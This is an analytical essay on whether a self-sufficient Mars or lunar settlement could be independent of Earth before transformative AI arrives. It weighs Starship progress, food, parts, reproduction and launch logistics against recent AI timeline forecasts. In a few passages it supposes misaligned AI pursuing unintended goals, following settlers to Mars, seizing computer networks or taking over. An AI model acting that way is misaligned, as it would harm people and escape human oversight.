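# Whether self-sufficient space settlement can arrive before transformative AI

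## What the question is and why the order of arrival matters

Some people propose settling the Moon, Mars or elsewhere so that humanity would survive a catastrophe on Earth. Earlier supporters of this idea worried mostly about asteroids and nuclear war. Many current supporters also count advanced AI among the greatest dangers, which raises the question of whether a self-sufficient settlement would exist before such AI does.

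*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes a much-retold conversation between Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX around 2012. Over lunch, Musk said he planned to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind.

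Other accounts differ on an important point, whether Hassabis said AI could reach Mars. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, quotes Hassabis on the visit. In that version, Musk gives world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation as his reasons for going to Mars, and Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list. Isaacson doesn't mention machines crossing space. The investor Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind, gave the bluntest version in a New York Times interview, which the blog post *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) excerpts. In Thiel's story, the two men were debating whose project was the most important in the world, and Hassabis said that his AI would be able to follow Musk to Mars. Thiel offered this only as the rough conversation, so his wording is weak evidence of what Hassabis said. But in all three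 versions, Musk talks about Mars, Hassabis answers with AI, and Musk falls silent.

A Mars settlement finished in time would protect people from an AI disaster confined to Earth, much as it would from an asteroid. If AI can follow them to Mars, finishing in time may not be enough. Isaacson recounts that in the spring of 2023 Musk speculated about how long people had to build a lasting colony on Mars before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth.

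### The dangers in question

Existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. This is narrower than the risk of a terrible disaster. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad illustrates the distinction with a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. A war that kills ninety-nine percent of humanity leaves survivors who need centuries to recover, while a war that kills everyone also prevents all the generations that might have followed. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse. Anyone who wants a space settlement as insurance must partly share that judgment, because a small town on Mars would do almost nothing for the billions dying on Earth, and its value would lie in the people who come afterwards.

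The definition also covers outcomes in which people survive. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković gives a mild example in which considerate aliens have settled the rest of the galaxy and humans live on in a sort of nature reserve on Earth. Nobody dies, but humanity never reaches its potential. A future in which machines hold power permanently and look after the remaining humans would also count.

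The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. It goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many planets on which a species discovers science and, almost at once, the means of destroying itself. Some of these civilisations limit what they may do and survive, while others perish. The post-peril risk is the risk per century that remains after the dangerous period ends. Thorstad, who has built a mathematical model of the hypothesis, shows that this risk is important in determining how much present-day safety efforts are worth.

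Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most research and production. Because this definition concerns effects, it leaves open whether the systems are conscious, whether there is one or millions, and whether they do what people want. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. An AI system can be transformative without being misaligned, which would be the good outcome. The AI transition is the whole period in which transformative AI is developed and spreads, however it turns out. It may last years, and a settlement could be established partway through.

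### Settlement as insurance

Sagan linked settlement to the time of perils. *Pale blue dot* (Sagan, 1994) argues that self-sufficient communities on many worlds would insulate the species from catastrophe, since a disaster on one world would probably leave the others unharmed. Sagan added that a permanent presence in space would improve the odds against dangers nobody has foreseen, which a defence against one particular threat cannot do. He also observed that the power to wipe ourselves out and the power to leave the planet come from the same technology and arrive within a few centuries of each other, in a planetary history of 4.5 billion years. The idea of a race between dangerous and protective technologies was there before anyone included AI in it, and Huang's *Sagan's rationale for human spaceflight* quotes Sagan as saying that "They are racing neck and neck."

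Ćirković takes a much longer view in his reply to Phil Torres, who had argued that expansion into space would split humanity into rival species in endless conflict. Ćirković argues that unless people develop space technology on a large scale, natural cataclysms will end human life on Earth within a tiny fraction of the time the planet stays habitable. He adds that Earth's biosphere is a single system, and so more fragile than many separate ones would be. He grants that shelters, food stores and DNA banks on Earth would give people more time, though he thinks people could do much of this more efficiently in space. His argument implies no deadline, since asteroids and supervolcanoes will be as good a reason to settle space in five hundred years as they are today.

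Musk's published case had no deadline either. In the journal *New Space* in 2017, he wrote that people will either stay on Earth until some extinction event comes or become a species with more than one planet, and that he had no immediate doomsday to prophesy. Jenkins (2017), in *How Elon Musk Plans to Create a ‘Self-Sustaining City’ on Mars*, summarised the paper as claiming that humanity will go extinct unless it colonises a new planet. Musk has since stressed how much would be lost with humanity. At Davos in January 2026, he said he thinks intelligent life beyond Earth is very unlikely, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*. If he is right, human extinction would leave the universe with no intelligent life. This makes extinction a greater loss but sets no date by which settlement must happen. Settlement could otherwise be a project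 for the centuries, but it can come too late if the danger is AI, which people are building now.

### What a hedge has to do

A hedge keeps part of what matters safe if the main plan fails. Here the main plan is that civilisation on Earth survives. The hedge has to exist before the failure and must not fail from the same cause.

*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, separates disasters that strike one world from joint risks that strike both. A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Over some period, let *j* be the chance of a disaster that destroys Earth and the settlement together. If no such disaster happens, let *e* be the chance that a local one destroys civilisation on Earth, and let *m* be the chance that the settlement then fails too, for reasons of its own. Without a settlement, the chance of losing everything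 is

*j* + (1 − *j*) × *e*.

With one, it is

*j* + (1 − *j*) × *e* × *m*.

The settlement shrinks the local part of the risk but, however reliable it is, does not change *j*, the risk of a disaster that reaches both worlds. Even a colony as likely to fail as to last would halve the local part. Practical Ethics lists hostile AI, along with alien invasion, among the threats unlikely to affect only one world, though the post adds that dispersal would give people more time to respond. Hassabis's point concerns whether AI belongs mainly in *e* or in *j*.

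The Practical Ethics post replies to a leader in *The Economist* that called the fear of near-term extinction claptrap because diseases and wars never kill everyone. The post argues that people, unlike nature, can design threats to do the greatest possible damage, and that a disaster short of extinction can leave the survivors exposed to the next one. It concedes that shelters on Earth would be far cheaper than a settlement on Mars, but Mars offers separation, since a long voyage works as a quarantine and any weapon would have to cross interplanetary space. One reader objected that Earth after a nuclear war and a pandemic would still be paradise compared with Mars, and that an enemy able to kill people in bunkers and submarines could easily send a few warheads further. This is a fair objection to settlement as a place to flee to. It has less force against a settlement that already has its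 own people and industry when the disaster comes, which is the kind the insurance argument needs.

### Outposts and self-sufficient settlements

An outpost is an inhabited off-Earth base that fails without supplies from Earth. A self-sufficient settlement is an off-Earth community that could survive and keep growing if shipments from Earth stopped for good. Musk makes the same distinction when he describes his Martian city as "not merely an outpost".

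A space settlement is self-sufficient if it would keep growing after Earth permanently stopped sending it anything, including food, spare parts, medicines and new people.

A crewed base that depends on Earth for spare parts is not self-sufficient, even if its crew can recycle their water, draw oxygen from local materials and grow some of their food. Pumps wear out, filters clog and electronics fail, and the replacements come from factories on Earth. Without resupply, the base lasts only until the first vital item runs out. To survive without Earth, the inhabitants would have to make the parts and the machines that produce them, and mine and refine the materials for both. They would also have to raise children and train them in every trade on which their lives depend. In the arithmetic above, an outpost has *m* equal to 1 because the loss of Earth eventually destroys the outpost too, so the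 total risk is the same as it would be without the outpost.

The words "for good" matter because any Mars base must get through long gaps between shipments anyway. A launch window, the period when Earth and Mars line up for an efficient flight, comes only about every 26 months. A crew could live through one gap on stored goods without being able to replace them. Growth matters too, because a community that can only hold steady can't replace the people it loses in accidents, and a handful of survivors who never increase would preserve very little of humanity's potential.

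A settlement could trade with Earth and still count as self-sufficient, as long as it could survive if the trade stopped. The number of residents or domes alone doesn't show whether it could, because a city of many thousands would still be an outpost if it had to import one indispensable kind of chip.

Antarctica gives some sense of how far apart the two are. People have kept bases there for decades, with air to breathe and unlimited ice to melt. Yet a commenter on the Practical Ethics post pointed out that no Antarctic colony even pays its own way, let alone supplies itself. The commenter held that a refuge must be economically self-contained to be useful. Ćirković, though enthusiastic, also speaks of the human failure to colonise Antarctica seriously.

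### Three orders of arrival

The question is whether a settlement would pass the self-sufficiency test before transformative AI arrives. Landing on Mars or establishing a permanent crew there before then would not be enough.

If the settlement comes first, it is already in place as a hedge when the AI transition begins. It then protects against any disaster that wrecks only Earth, such as a war between rival states over AI or a plague designed with AI. It may not protect against misaligned AI that can reach other planets, or against AI that the settlers bring with them. Software can travel between planets by radio in minutes. Thiel made a political version of this point in the interview that *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* excerpts, saying that "the woke A.I." and the socialist government would both follow Musk to Mars. A settlement must therefore come first to offer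 protection when the transition begins, but coming first may not be enough.

If AI comes first and settlement continues at its old pace, the whole transition takes place while every human being, including anyone living on the Moon or Mars, still depends on Earth. If the transition goes badly enough to end civilisation on Earth, the outposts will eventually fail too, so anyone who trusted in settlement for protection from this danger was in practice relying on the transition going well. If it does go well, a settlement built afterwards could still guard against later dangers, and its value would depend on the size of the post-peril risk. Some people expect capable AI to bring that risk close to zero, for instance by placing civilisation under a single authority able to manage it. Thorstad mentions this argument in *High risk, low reward* but leaves it aside.

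The remaining possibility is that AI comes first and then builds the settlement. Machines that automate most research and production on Earth might also design the habitats, run the mines and assemble the factories on Mars, much faster than human crews could. The settlement might then be ready before the transition is over, perhaps before its most dangerous stage. Whether it offers safety in time depends on how long the interval is between AI becoming able to build it and the danger striking. However, the systems that build the refuge, and probably run its air and water, may be the same ones people want refuge from. Settlers would then depend on those systems from the first day, so the settlement could protect them only from other dangers, and only if the systems were trustworthy.

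Musk's conduct in 2023 is consistent with not knowing which of these he was facing. He told Isaacson in Austin that getting to Mars had become far more pressing, then added that he also had to work on making AI safe and was starting an AI company to do it.

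## How long a settlement would take to become independent of Earth

The largest plans for settling the Moon or Mars depend on Starship, a rocket that SpaceX builds and tests in Texas. SpaceX means to reuse both the booster, called Super Heavy, and the upper stage, called the ship, which carries the cargo or crew. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). On 14 November, the launch tower's mechanical arms caught a returning ship for the first time, after a flight of about 22.5 hours. The booster from that flight came down in the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm, though SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier tests.

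These catches matter because a settlement needs cheap and frequent flights. SpaceX has yet to show that it can fly either part again quickly (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*). Musk aims for 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030, more than one an hour, mainly to launch satellites, including a million orbiting data centres. If that business succeeds, it could pay for a launch industry that settlers could also use.

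The largest gap is refuelling in space. A ship reaches Earth orbit with its tanks almost empty, so tankers have to refill it before it can go further. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* gives an estimate of 10 to 20 tanker flights per lunar lander, with a depot ship collecting the propellant in orbit beforehand. Werner (2026), in *SpaceX Starship Will Need To Re-Fuel 22 Times In Space*, puts the number at 22 and adds that nobody has refuelled a rocket this way. Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, calls the number unknown and describes a plan to refuel the lander in two separate orbits. A launch listing, *Propellant Transfer Demonstration (Target)*, gives early 2027 as the date for the first transfer between two ships. That transfer would move a little more than 10 tonnes of liquid oxygen, less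 than one percent of what a ship's tanks hold.

SpaceX has not landed a Starship on the Moon or Mars either. The heaviest object anyone has landed safely on Mars is NASA's Perseverance rover, at about one tonne, and SpaceX wants to land a hundred tonnes of cargo at a time. People or machines on Mars would also have to make the propellant for any return flight.

A launch window to Mars opened in November 2026. Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026) projected that five ships would leave in it, with crews following within five to seven years if the ships arrived intact. No Starship could have made the trip, because SpaceX had not yet refuelled one in orbit. The next window comes around the end of 2028, so the first Starship can't reach Mars before 2029.

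### National plans for the Moon

NASA plans to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, on the Artemis IV mission. In the summer of 2027, the Artemis III crew will practise docking in Earth orbit with two competing landers, one from SpaceX and one from Blue Origin, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk's SpaceX and Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin will face off* (2026). NASA won't choose between them until tests make one the obvious choice, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

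The 2028 landing date is in doubt. NASA's inspector general found SpaceX's lander well behind schedule, and *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that the landing date had already slipped repeatedly. Blue Origin's lander was at least eight months late, according to RTTNews' *NASA Raises Concerns Over SpaceX's Lunar Landing Timeline*. A lack of money is not the obvious cause, since NASA had committed nearly $7 billion to the landers since 2019 and expected to spend more than $18 billion by 2030, according to NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*. CSIS's *What Comes Next for Artemis?* highlights two milestones SpaceX has not reached, refuelling in space and an uncrewed test flight to the Moon.

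In March 2026 NASA also announced plans for a base near the lunar south pole. The Space Review's *Igniting a new vision for NASA* (2026) sets out three phases. Until 2028 NASA will send robots and test equipment. From 2028 to 2031 it will begin building, with two crewed visits a year. From 2032 it will support long stays. The first two phases should cost $10 billion each and the third at least as much. Carlos Garcia-Galan, who runs the programme, told Scientific American that the main challenge is the number of landings. *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* counts 20 robotic landers and at least two crewed landings in 2027 and 2028 alone.

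Even if built on schedule, this base would not be self-sufficient. Its third phase includes routine supply flights from Earth, and Garcia-Galan calls it an outpost. The International Space Station shows how much work even a small outpost takes. According to NASA, designing and building it took 37 shuttle flights, 160 spacewalks, two decades and more than $100 billion. The station usually houses about seven people, who would have to leave within months if the supply ships stopped.

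China aims to land astronauts on the Moon around 2030. It and Russia plan to build a basic research station there by 2035 and expand it by 2050. Neither government has published a plan for a base that could be independent of Earth.

### Musk's schedule and his record

Musk is more ambitious. In February 2026 he wrote on X that SpaceX had turned its attention to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which it might achieve in less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take more than twenty. SpaceX would begin the Martian city in about five to seven years, and his most hopeful estimate for getting people to Mars is about five years. In July he said he hoped to take up to tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years. Folk (2026) reported in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* that he admitted this was an outrageous number when only a dozen or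 so people had ever been to the Moon.

He puts the Moon first because engineers can learn faster there. A ship can leave for the Moon about every ten days and arrive in two days, but it can leave for Mars only every 26 months and then needs about six months to get there. Over ten years, engineers would have about 365 chances to send an improved pump to the Moon, and four or five to send one to Mars. This is a good reason to practise on the Moon, but a weaker reason to expect a settlement there to become independent. People need carbon and nitrogen for food, plastics and most medicines, and lunar soil holds very little of either, while the Martian air contains both. The ice at the Moon's poles may contain some, though nobody has mined it.

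Musk's earlier promises are some guide to how reliable his new ones are. The table lists promises he made at a technology conference in 2016, at a space congress in Adelaide in 2017, at SpaceX events in 2018 and 2019, at an award ceremony in Berlin in 2020, and on X in 2024.

| When Musk spoke | What he expected | Promised date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | People leave for Mars | 2024 | Not attempted |
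| September 2017 | Two cargo ships land on Mars | 2022 | Not attempted; 2029 at the earliest |
| September 2018 | Passengers fly around the Moon | 2023 | The customer cancelled in 2024 |
| September 2019 | Starship reaches orbit | By about March 2020 | Done on 28 September 2026 |
| December 2020 | People land on Mars | 2026, or 2024 with luck | Not attempted |
| September 2024 | Uncrewed ships leave for Mars | Late 2026 | Not possible without refuelling |

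Of three steps toward Mars that Musk predicted, only Starship reaching orbit has happened. He said it would take six months, and it took exactly seven years. He promised a cargo landing on Mars in five years, but it will take at least eleven. In 2016 he expected people to leave for Mars in eight years. Ten years later, the first people on Mars are still five to seven years away.

SpaceX's smaller Falcon rockets also arrived late, but they now dominate the launch business. Two Starship flights lost the ship on the way up, and after the next test, the ninth, in May 2025, The Space Review wrote of new doubts about SpaceX's Moon and Mars schedules. Within eighteen months, the company had reached orbit and caught a ship. Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, still finds major capabilities missing for both destinations. A fair adjustment is to multiply Musk's longer intervals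 by at least two, which moves the lunar city to the late 2040s and the first people on Mars to around 2040. People in both places would depend on supplies from Earth.

### From the first landing to independence

Growing food would take more power than anything else in a settlement. An adult eats food worth about 120 watts, averaged over the day. Good crops turn one or two percent of the light they receive into food energy, and lamps turn roughly half of their electricity into light that plants can use. Growing one person's food indoors therefore takes 12 to 24 kilowatts around the clock. A 20-kilowatt reactor, the size NASA wants to launch towards Mars in 2028, would feed about one person. A million people would need 12 to 24 gigawatts, the output of a dozen or two large nuclear power stations. Greenhouses could use sunlight instead, but Mars gets less than half as much of it as Earth, and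 dust storms can dim it for weeks. Near the lunar south pole, periods without usable sunlight can last for months. Money can speed up building the power supply, since engineers know how to build reactors and solar panels and could make many at once.

Air and water are further along. Between 2021 and 2023, an instrument on the Perseverance rover made oxygen from Martian air sixteen times. It made only 122 grams in total, as much as one person breathes in three and a half hours, but the method works and a bigger machine would make more. The space station recovers about 98 percent of its crew's water, and Mars has plenty of ice to replace what a settlement would lose. Supplying air and water is also mostly a question of money, although only years of operation will show how often the machines break down.

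Nobody has yet lived for several years entirely on food grown in a sealed habitat. In the best-known attempt, eight people spent two years, starting in 1991, inside Biosphere 2, a set of airtight greenhouses in Arizona. They grew most of their food but were hungry. Microbes in the rich soil also used up oxygen, which fell from about 21 percent of the air to 14 percent, and the managers had to pump in more. Settlers on Mars would have had to make the extra oxygen themselves. The shortage took more than a year to become dangerous and longer to explain, and slow faults like this make the development of food production hard to speed up. A well-funded programme could test fifty sealed habitats in the desert at once, but it would still have to run them for five years to find faults that take that long to appear.

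<br>

Spare parts are a deeper problem because industries depend on each other. To make the rubber seal in a water pump, for example, settlers need a polymer, and to make the polymer they need a chemical plant that can turn carbon dioxide and water into the right molecules. The plant needs catalysts, steel vessels, sensors and valves, and the valves contain seals too. On Earth, thousands of firms in dozens of countries share this work. Settlers can reduce the number of different things they have to make by building everything from a few standard parts and accepting heavier, cruder machines, but a single missing item may be enough to stop production of the rest. More money would pay for more engineers, but each new plant would still have to run for a while before its operators knew which parts wear out.

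Computer chips are the standard example of something that a small community can't make. One of the machines that print the most advanced chips weighs about 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts. But chips like those of the 1980s could run a settlement's pumps and reactors, and a much simpler factory can make them. Chips are also so light that one ship could bring enough for decades. That stockpile would give the settlers time to build their own factory. Until they did, the settlement would not be independent, because its chips would eventually run out.

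Many medicines don't keep for long. Researchers at Duke University found in 2024 that more than half of the drugs stocked on the International Space Station would expire before the end of a three-year trip to Mars. Settlers would need to produce antibiotics, anaesthetics, insulin and vaccines, each by a different process and most in tiny amounts. Engineered microbes could make many of these in small vats, so producing medicine would be easier than the size of Earth's drug industry suggests.

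Births need the most calendar time. No human has been pregnant in space, and no mammal has gone from conception to birth there. Rats that spent part of their pregnancy in orbit gave birth after landing, and mouse embryos have developed for a few days on the space station. These experiments were all done in weightlessness. The only evidence on people in lunar gravity, a sixth of Earth's, comes from Apollo astronauts who stayed three days at most. There is no evidence on people in Martian gravity, which is a little over a third of Earth's.

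A careful programme would start with mice in a centrifuge that imitates Martian gravity, go on to several generations of larger animals, and only then let people try to have children. The first child would take close to twenty years to grow up. Doctors would learn about her bones and heart as she grew, and about her own pregnancies later. However much money was spent, it would take at least 25 years from the first permanent base to learn whether people can grow up healthy on Mars, and about 45 for a second generation to grow up.

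Settlers could have children without waiting for medical proof. If all went well, the settlement would be able to replace its people long before any doctor could prove it. A crew that arrived at age thirty and lost contact with Earth would have about thirty-five working years to raise and train its successors. So the biological delay limits how soon anyone could rely on the settlement more than how soon it might be independent. If Martian gravity harms children, people would have to spend their pregnancies and childhoods in large rotating habitats, which nobody has built.

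### Moving a million tonnes

Since 2019, Musk has used a figure of one million tonnes for the cargo that ships would have to bring to Mars before local industry could take over. He wrote that year that moving it would take about twenty years and would "hopefully" be enough to make a Mars base sustainable. At 100 tonnes a landing, that would take 10,000 landings, or 1,000 in each of ten launch windows. The tenth window comes nineteen and a half years after the first.

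Each cargo ship also needs tankers. In his 2017 paper, Musk expected three to five tanker flights for each ship bound for Mars, while current estimates for the lunar lander run from 10 to 22. The lunar number may be too high for Mars, because a ship arriving there can use the atmosphere to slow down, while a lunar lander has to brake with its engines alone and keep enough propellant to lift its crew off again. The table covers the whole range, and its last column compares the yearly launch rate with the somewhat more than 320 orbital launch attempts made worldwide in 2025.

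| Tanker flights per cargo ship | Total launches | Launches a year over 20 years | Compared with the world in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60,000 | 3,000 | 9 times |
| 10 | 110,000 | 5,500 | 17 times |
| 20 | 210,000 | 10,500 | 33 times |
| 22 | 230,000 | 11,500 | 36 times |

At the 2025 rate, the 110,000 launches in the second row would take more than three centuries. But launch rates can grow quickly. SpaceX increased its Falcon launches from 31 in 2021 to 165 in 2025. At that growth rate, it would pass 5,500 a year in about nine years. Musk's target of 10,000 Starship launches a year would nearly cover even the third row if almost none of them carried satellites. But Starship has made fifteen test flights in three and a half years.

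The windows make the traffic harder to manage than the yearly averages suggest. A window lasts about a month, so a thousand ships would have to leave at a rate of more than thirty a day, and they would reach Mars in a similar rush. Depots would have to store most of the propellant in orbit for up to two years without letting it boil away. Even at $10 million a launch, far less than any large rocket costs now, 110,000 launches would cost $1.1 trillion. The United States could afford that over twenty years, but it is less clear who would want to pay, since the cargo would earn nothing on Earth.

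A million tonnes may also be too little. For a city of a million people, it comes to one tonne each. The International Space Station weighs some 420 tonnes, or 60 tonnes for each person aboard, and it makes almost nothing for itself. At that ratio, a million tonnes would house fewer than 17,000 people. Musk's figure is enough only if settlers make nearly all the heavy things locally, such as walls, tanks, pipes and furnaces, and import just the machines needed to start production. Robots and factories on the Moon could cut the amount that has to come from Earth, but nobody has run such a factory. Without them, the cargo campaign would deliver the beginnings of an industry that would take more years to complete.

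### Published estimates

Few people have estimated how long the whole path would take. In his 2017 paper, Musk estimated 40 to 100 years from the first ship to a fully self-sustaining civilisation of a million people. He calculated that a fleet of a thousand ships, each carrying about a hundred people or more, would need 20 to 50 launch windows to transport the settlers and their cargo. He counted only transport time and assumed that industry on Mars would keep up with the arrivals. If the first ship lands in 2029, his estimate implies a self-sustaining settlement between 2069 and 2129. He has since given much shorter estimates, although none of the hardware he described in 2017 arrived early.

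In *Feeding One Million People on Mars* (2019), the planetary scientists Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt modelled when local food production could meet the needs of a settlement growing through immigration and births. Their settlers eat plants, insects, and meat and dairy products grown from cells, since cattle would need too much space. Crops grow under electric light in tunnels, and the settlement would import large amounts of food for decades while it dug them. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) takes their result to mean that a Martian colony would need at least one hundred years before it could feed a million people, and treats food as a minimal stand-in for everything else a colony must produce.

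That century depends on the settlement's target size. New arrivals need food from their first day, but the tunnels for growing it take time to dig, so a fast-growing city takes longer to feed itself. A town that stopped at 20,000 people could feed itself much sooner, but it would have fewer people to make everything else. That trade-off explains why estimates of the smallest workable population differ so widely. In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti estimated 110 people by comparing the hours of work that survival requires each year with the hours the settlers have. He assumed that they could share equipment very efficiently and live with simple technology. In a 2010 essay, *Insufficient data*, the novelist Charles Stross guessed that maintaining present-day technology would take at least 100 million people because of the number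 of specialised trades.

Salotti's figure is nearly a million times smaller than Stross's, but each could be right about the question he asked. With good tools and farmland, 110 people might well survive on Earth, but on Mars they would also need working air systems from the first hour. A Mars settlement couldn't fall back on simple technology, because it would have to maintain pressure vessels, reactors and electronics. It would still need much less than the whole modern economy, since it wouldn't have to make things like airliners or televisions. A minimum population somewhere between tens of thousands and a few million seems plausible. The range is wide because no one has tried to list all the parts a settlement would need.

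Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, began *A City on Mars* (2023) as enthusiasts for space settlement and finished it as sceptics. They think that supporters have focused on rockets and neglected reproduction, sealed ecosystems and space law, and that cheap launches solve the part of the problem that was already closest to being solved. They recommend researching for a long time and then sending many people at once, because a small early colony would be fragile and might trap children in a place that harms them. They set no date, but following their advice would take several decades before the first large group left, and much of the research they want, especially on reproduction, has barely begun.

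Forecasting sites are of limited help here. Metaculus users have estimated when the first human will land on Mars and how likely it is that a million people will live there by a given year, but neither event would show that a settlement could survive without Earth.

### Three dates without transformative AI

If AI stops improving at roughly its present level and people do most of the building with ordinary machines, a reasonable early date for a self-sufficient settlement is **2065**. This requires the first crew to land on Mars in the early 2030s, close to Musk's current hopes. The thousand-ship fleets must start within a few years of that landing and finish their ten launch windows in the mid-2050s. Settlers must have children by 2040, without waiting for the animal studies, and the children must grow up healthy. The last missing parts take another ten years. Every stage must succeed at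 the first attempt, and funding must continue throughout. The chance of independence by 2065 is perhaps one in twenty. A lunar settlement could start sooner, but its shortage of carbon and nitrogen would probably cancel out the time gained.

The central estimate for independence is **2140**, with even odds that it comes earlier or later. This assumes that the first crew reaches Mars around 2040, based on doubling Musk's interval, and that building then takes a century, as Cannon and Britt's work suggests for food. A smaller settlement might feed itself sooner than their city of a million, but it would also have to produce the chemicals, medicine and machine parts that their model leaves out, so the two corrections may roughly cancel out. The upper end of Musk's 2017 range also gives 2140 if counted from a first landing in 2040 instead of 2029.

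A late estimate for independence is **2300**, with perhaps a one in four chance that it comes after that or never. It is easy to imagine independence taking this long because people have already followed much of the same path in Antarctica. Governments would reach Mars in the 2050s or 2060s, keep a few research stations there for a century and find no reason to do more, since importing a pump would always be cheaper than building a pump factory. Independence would come only after somebody decided to pay for it as a goal in itself, and building it would then take another century or longer.

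## When transformative AI is expected

Even on an optimistic schedule, a settlement would not be independent of Earth until about 2065. Some AI forecasters expect decisive advances as early as 2027. Their dates are hard to compare, though, because they are predicting different events.

### Four milestones

These are the usual milestones, in the order in which forecasters expect them:

- An automated coder, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it, is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
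- A superhuman AI researcher, as defined by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- Expert-beating AI does virtually every task better than the top human experts. It could take over all white-collar work.
- The transformation of the physical economy comes when AI and robots run most factories, mines, farms and building sites.

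Better coding speeds up AI research, and AI that can do the research can design its own successors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects this process, called recursive self-improvement, to lead quickly from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outperforms experts. Automating the physical economy comes last because mines and factories need machines and materials as well as intelligence.

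A self-sufficient settlement is a hedge against AI only if it exists before AI could first destroy civilisation on Earth, so its arrival should be compared with that date. The closest milestone that people forecast is AI that outperforms human experts. Such AI could design a plague, help one state attack another or seize control of computer networks before robots had rebuilt any factories. AI that was superhuman only at AI research would have changed little outside the laboratory at first, although it might change much more within months. The transformation of the physical economy would come too late to serve as the deadline, and it matters more for whether AI could build a settlement itself.

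AI that outperforms experts counts as transformative only once people, or the AI itself, use it on a large enough scale to change the world. Whether one uses the date such AI is first built or the date it becomes transformative matters little if large-scale use follows within a year or two, but matters a lot if it takes decades.

### The newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published its latest forecasts on 10 November 2026. The forecasters all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They put the chance of AI that outperforms experts before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

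They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance explained about 80 percent of the acceleration.

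By that calculation, AI alone raised the pace of progress to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Progress that used to take a year would now take about seven months. In the group's own model, the chance of this much acceleration by November 2026 had been less than 4 percent, even with the settings of its most aggressive forecaster. They then used several methods to work out what the faster pace implies.

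| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff say they get from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rising share of research work that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each gain in a general capability score | July or December 2027 |
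| Use a simple model of self-improving software by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates agree closely, but most of the methods rely on the same few months of evidence from one company. METR estimates that progress accelerated to between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80 percent of that smaller acceleration, it would have raised the pace to only 1.3 times the old one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. The February 2027 date deserves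 particular caution because it comes from the model that failed to predict the acceleration, a failure that remains unexplained.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

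Larger groups have given later dates, but those forecasts are older. In January 2025, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2031. The criteria were demanding and included a robot assembling a model car from instructions.

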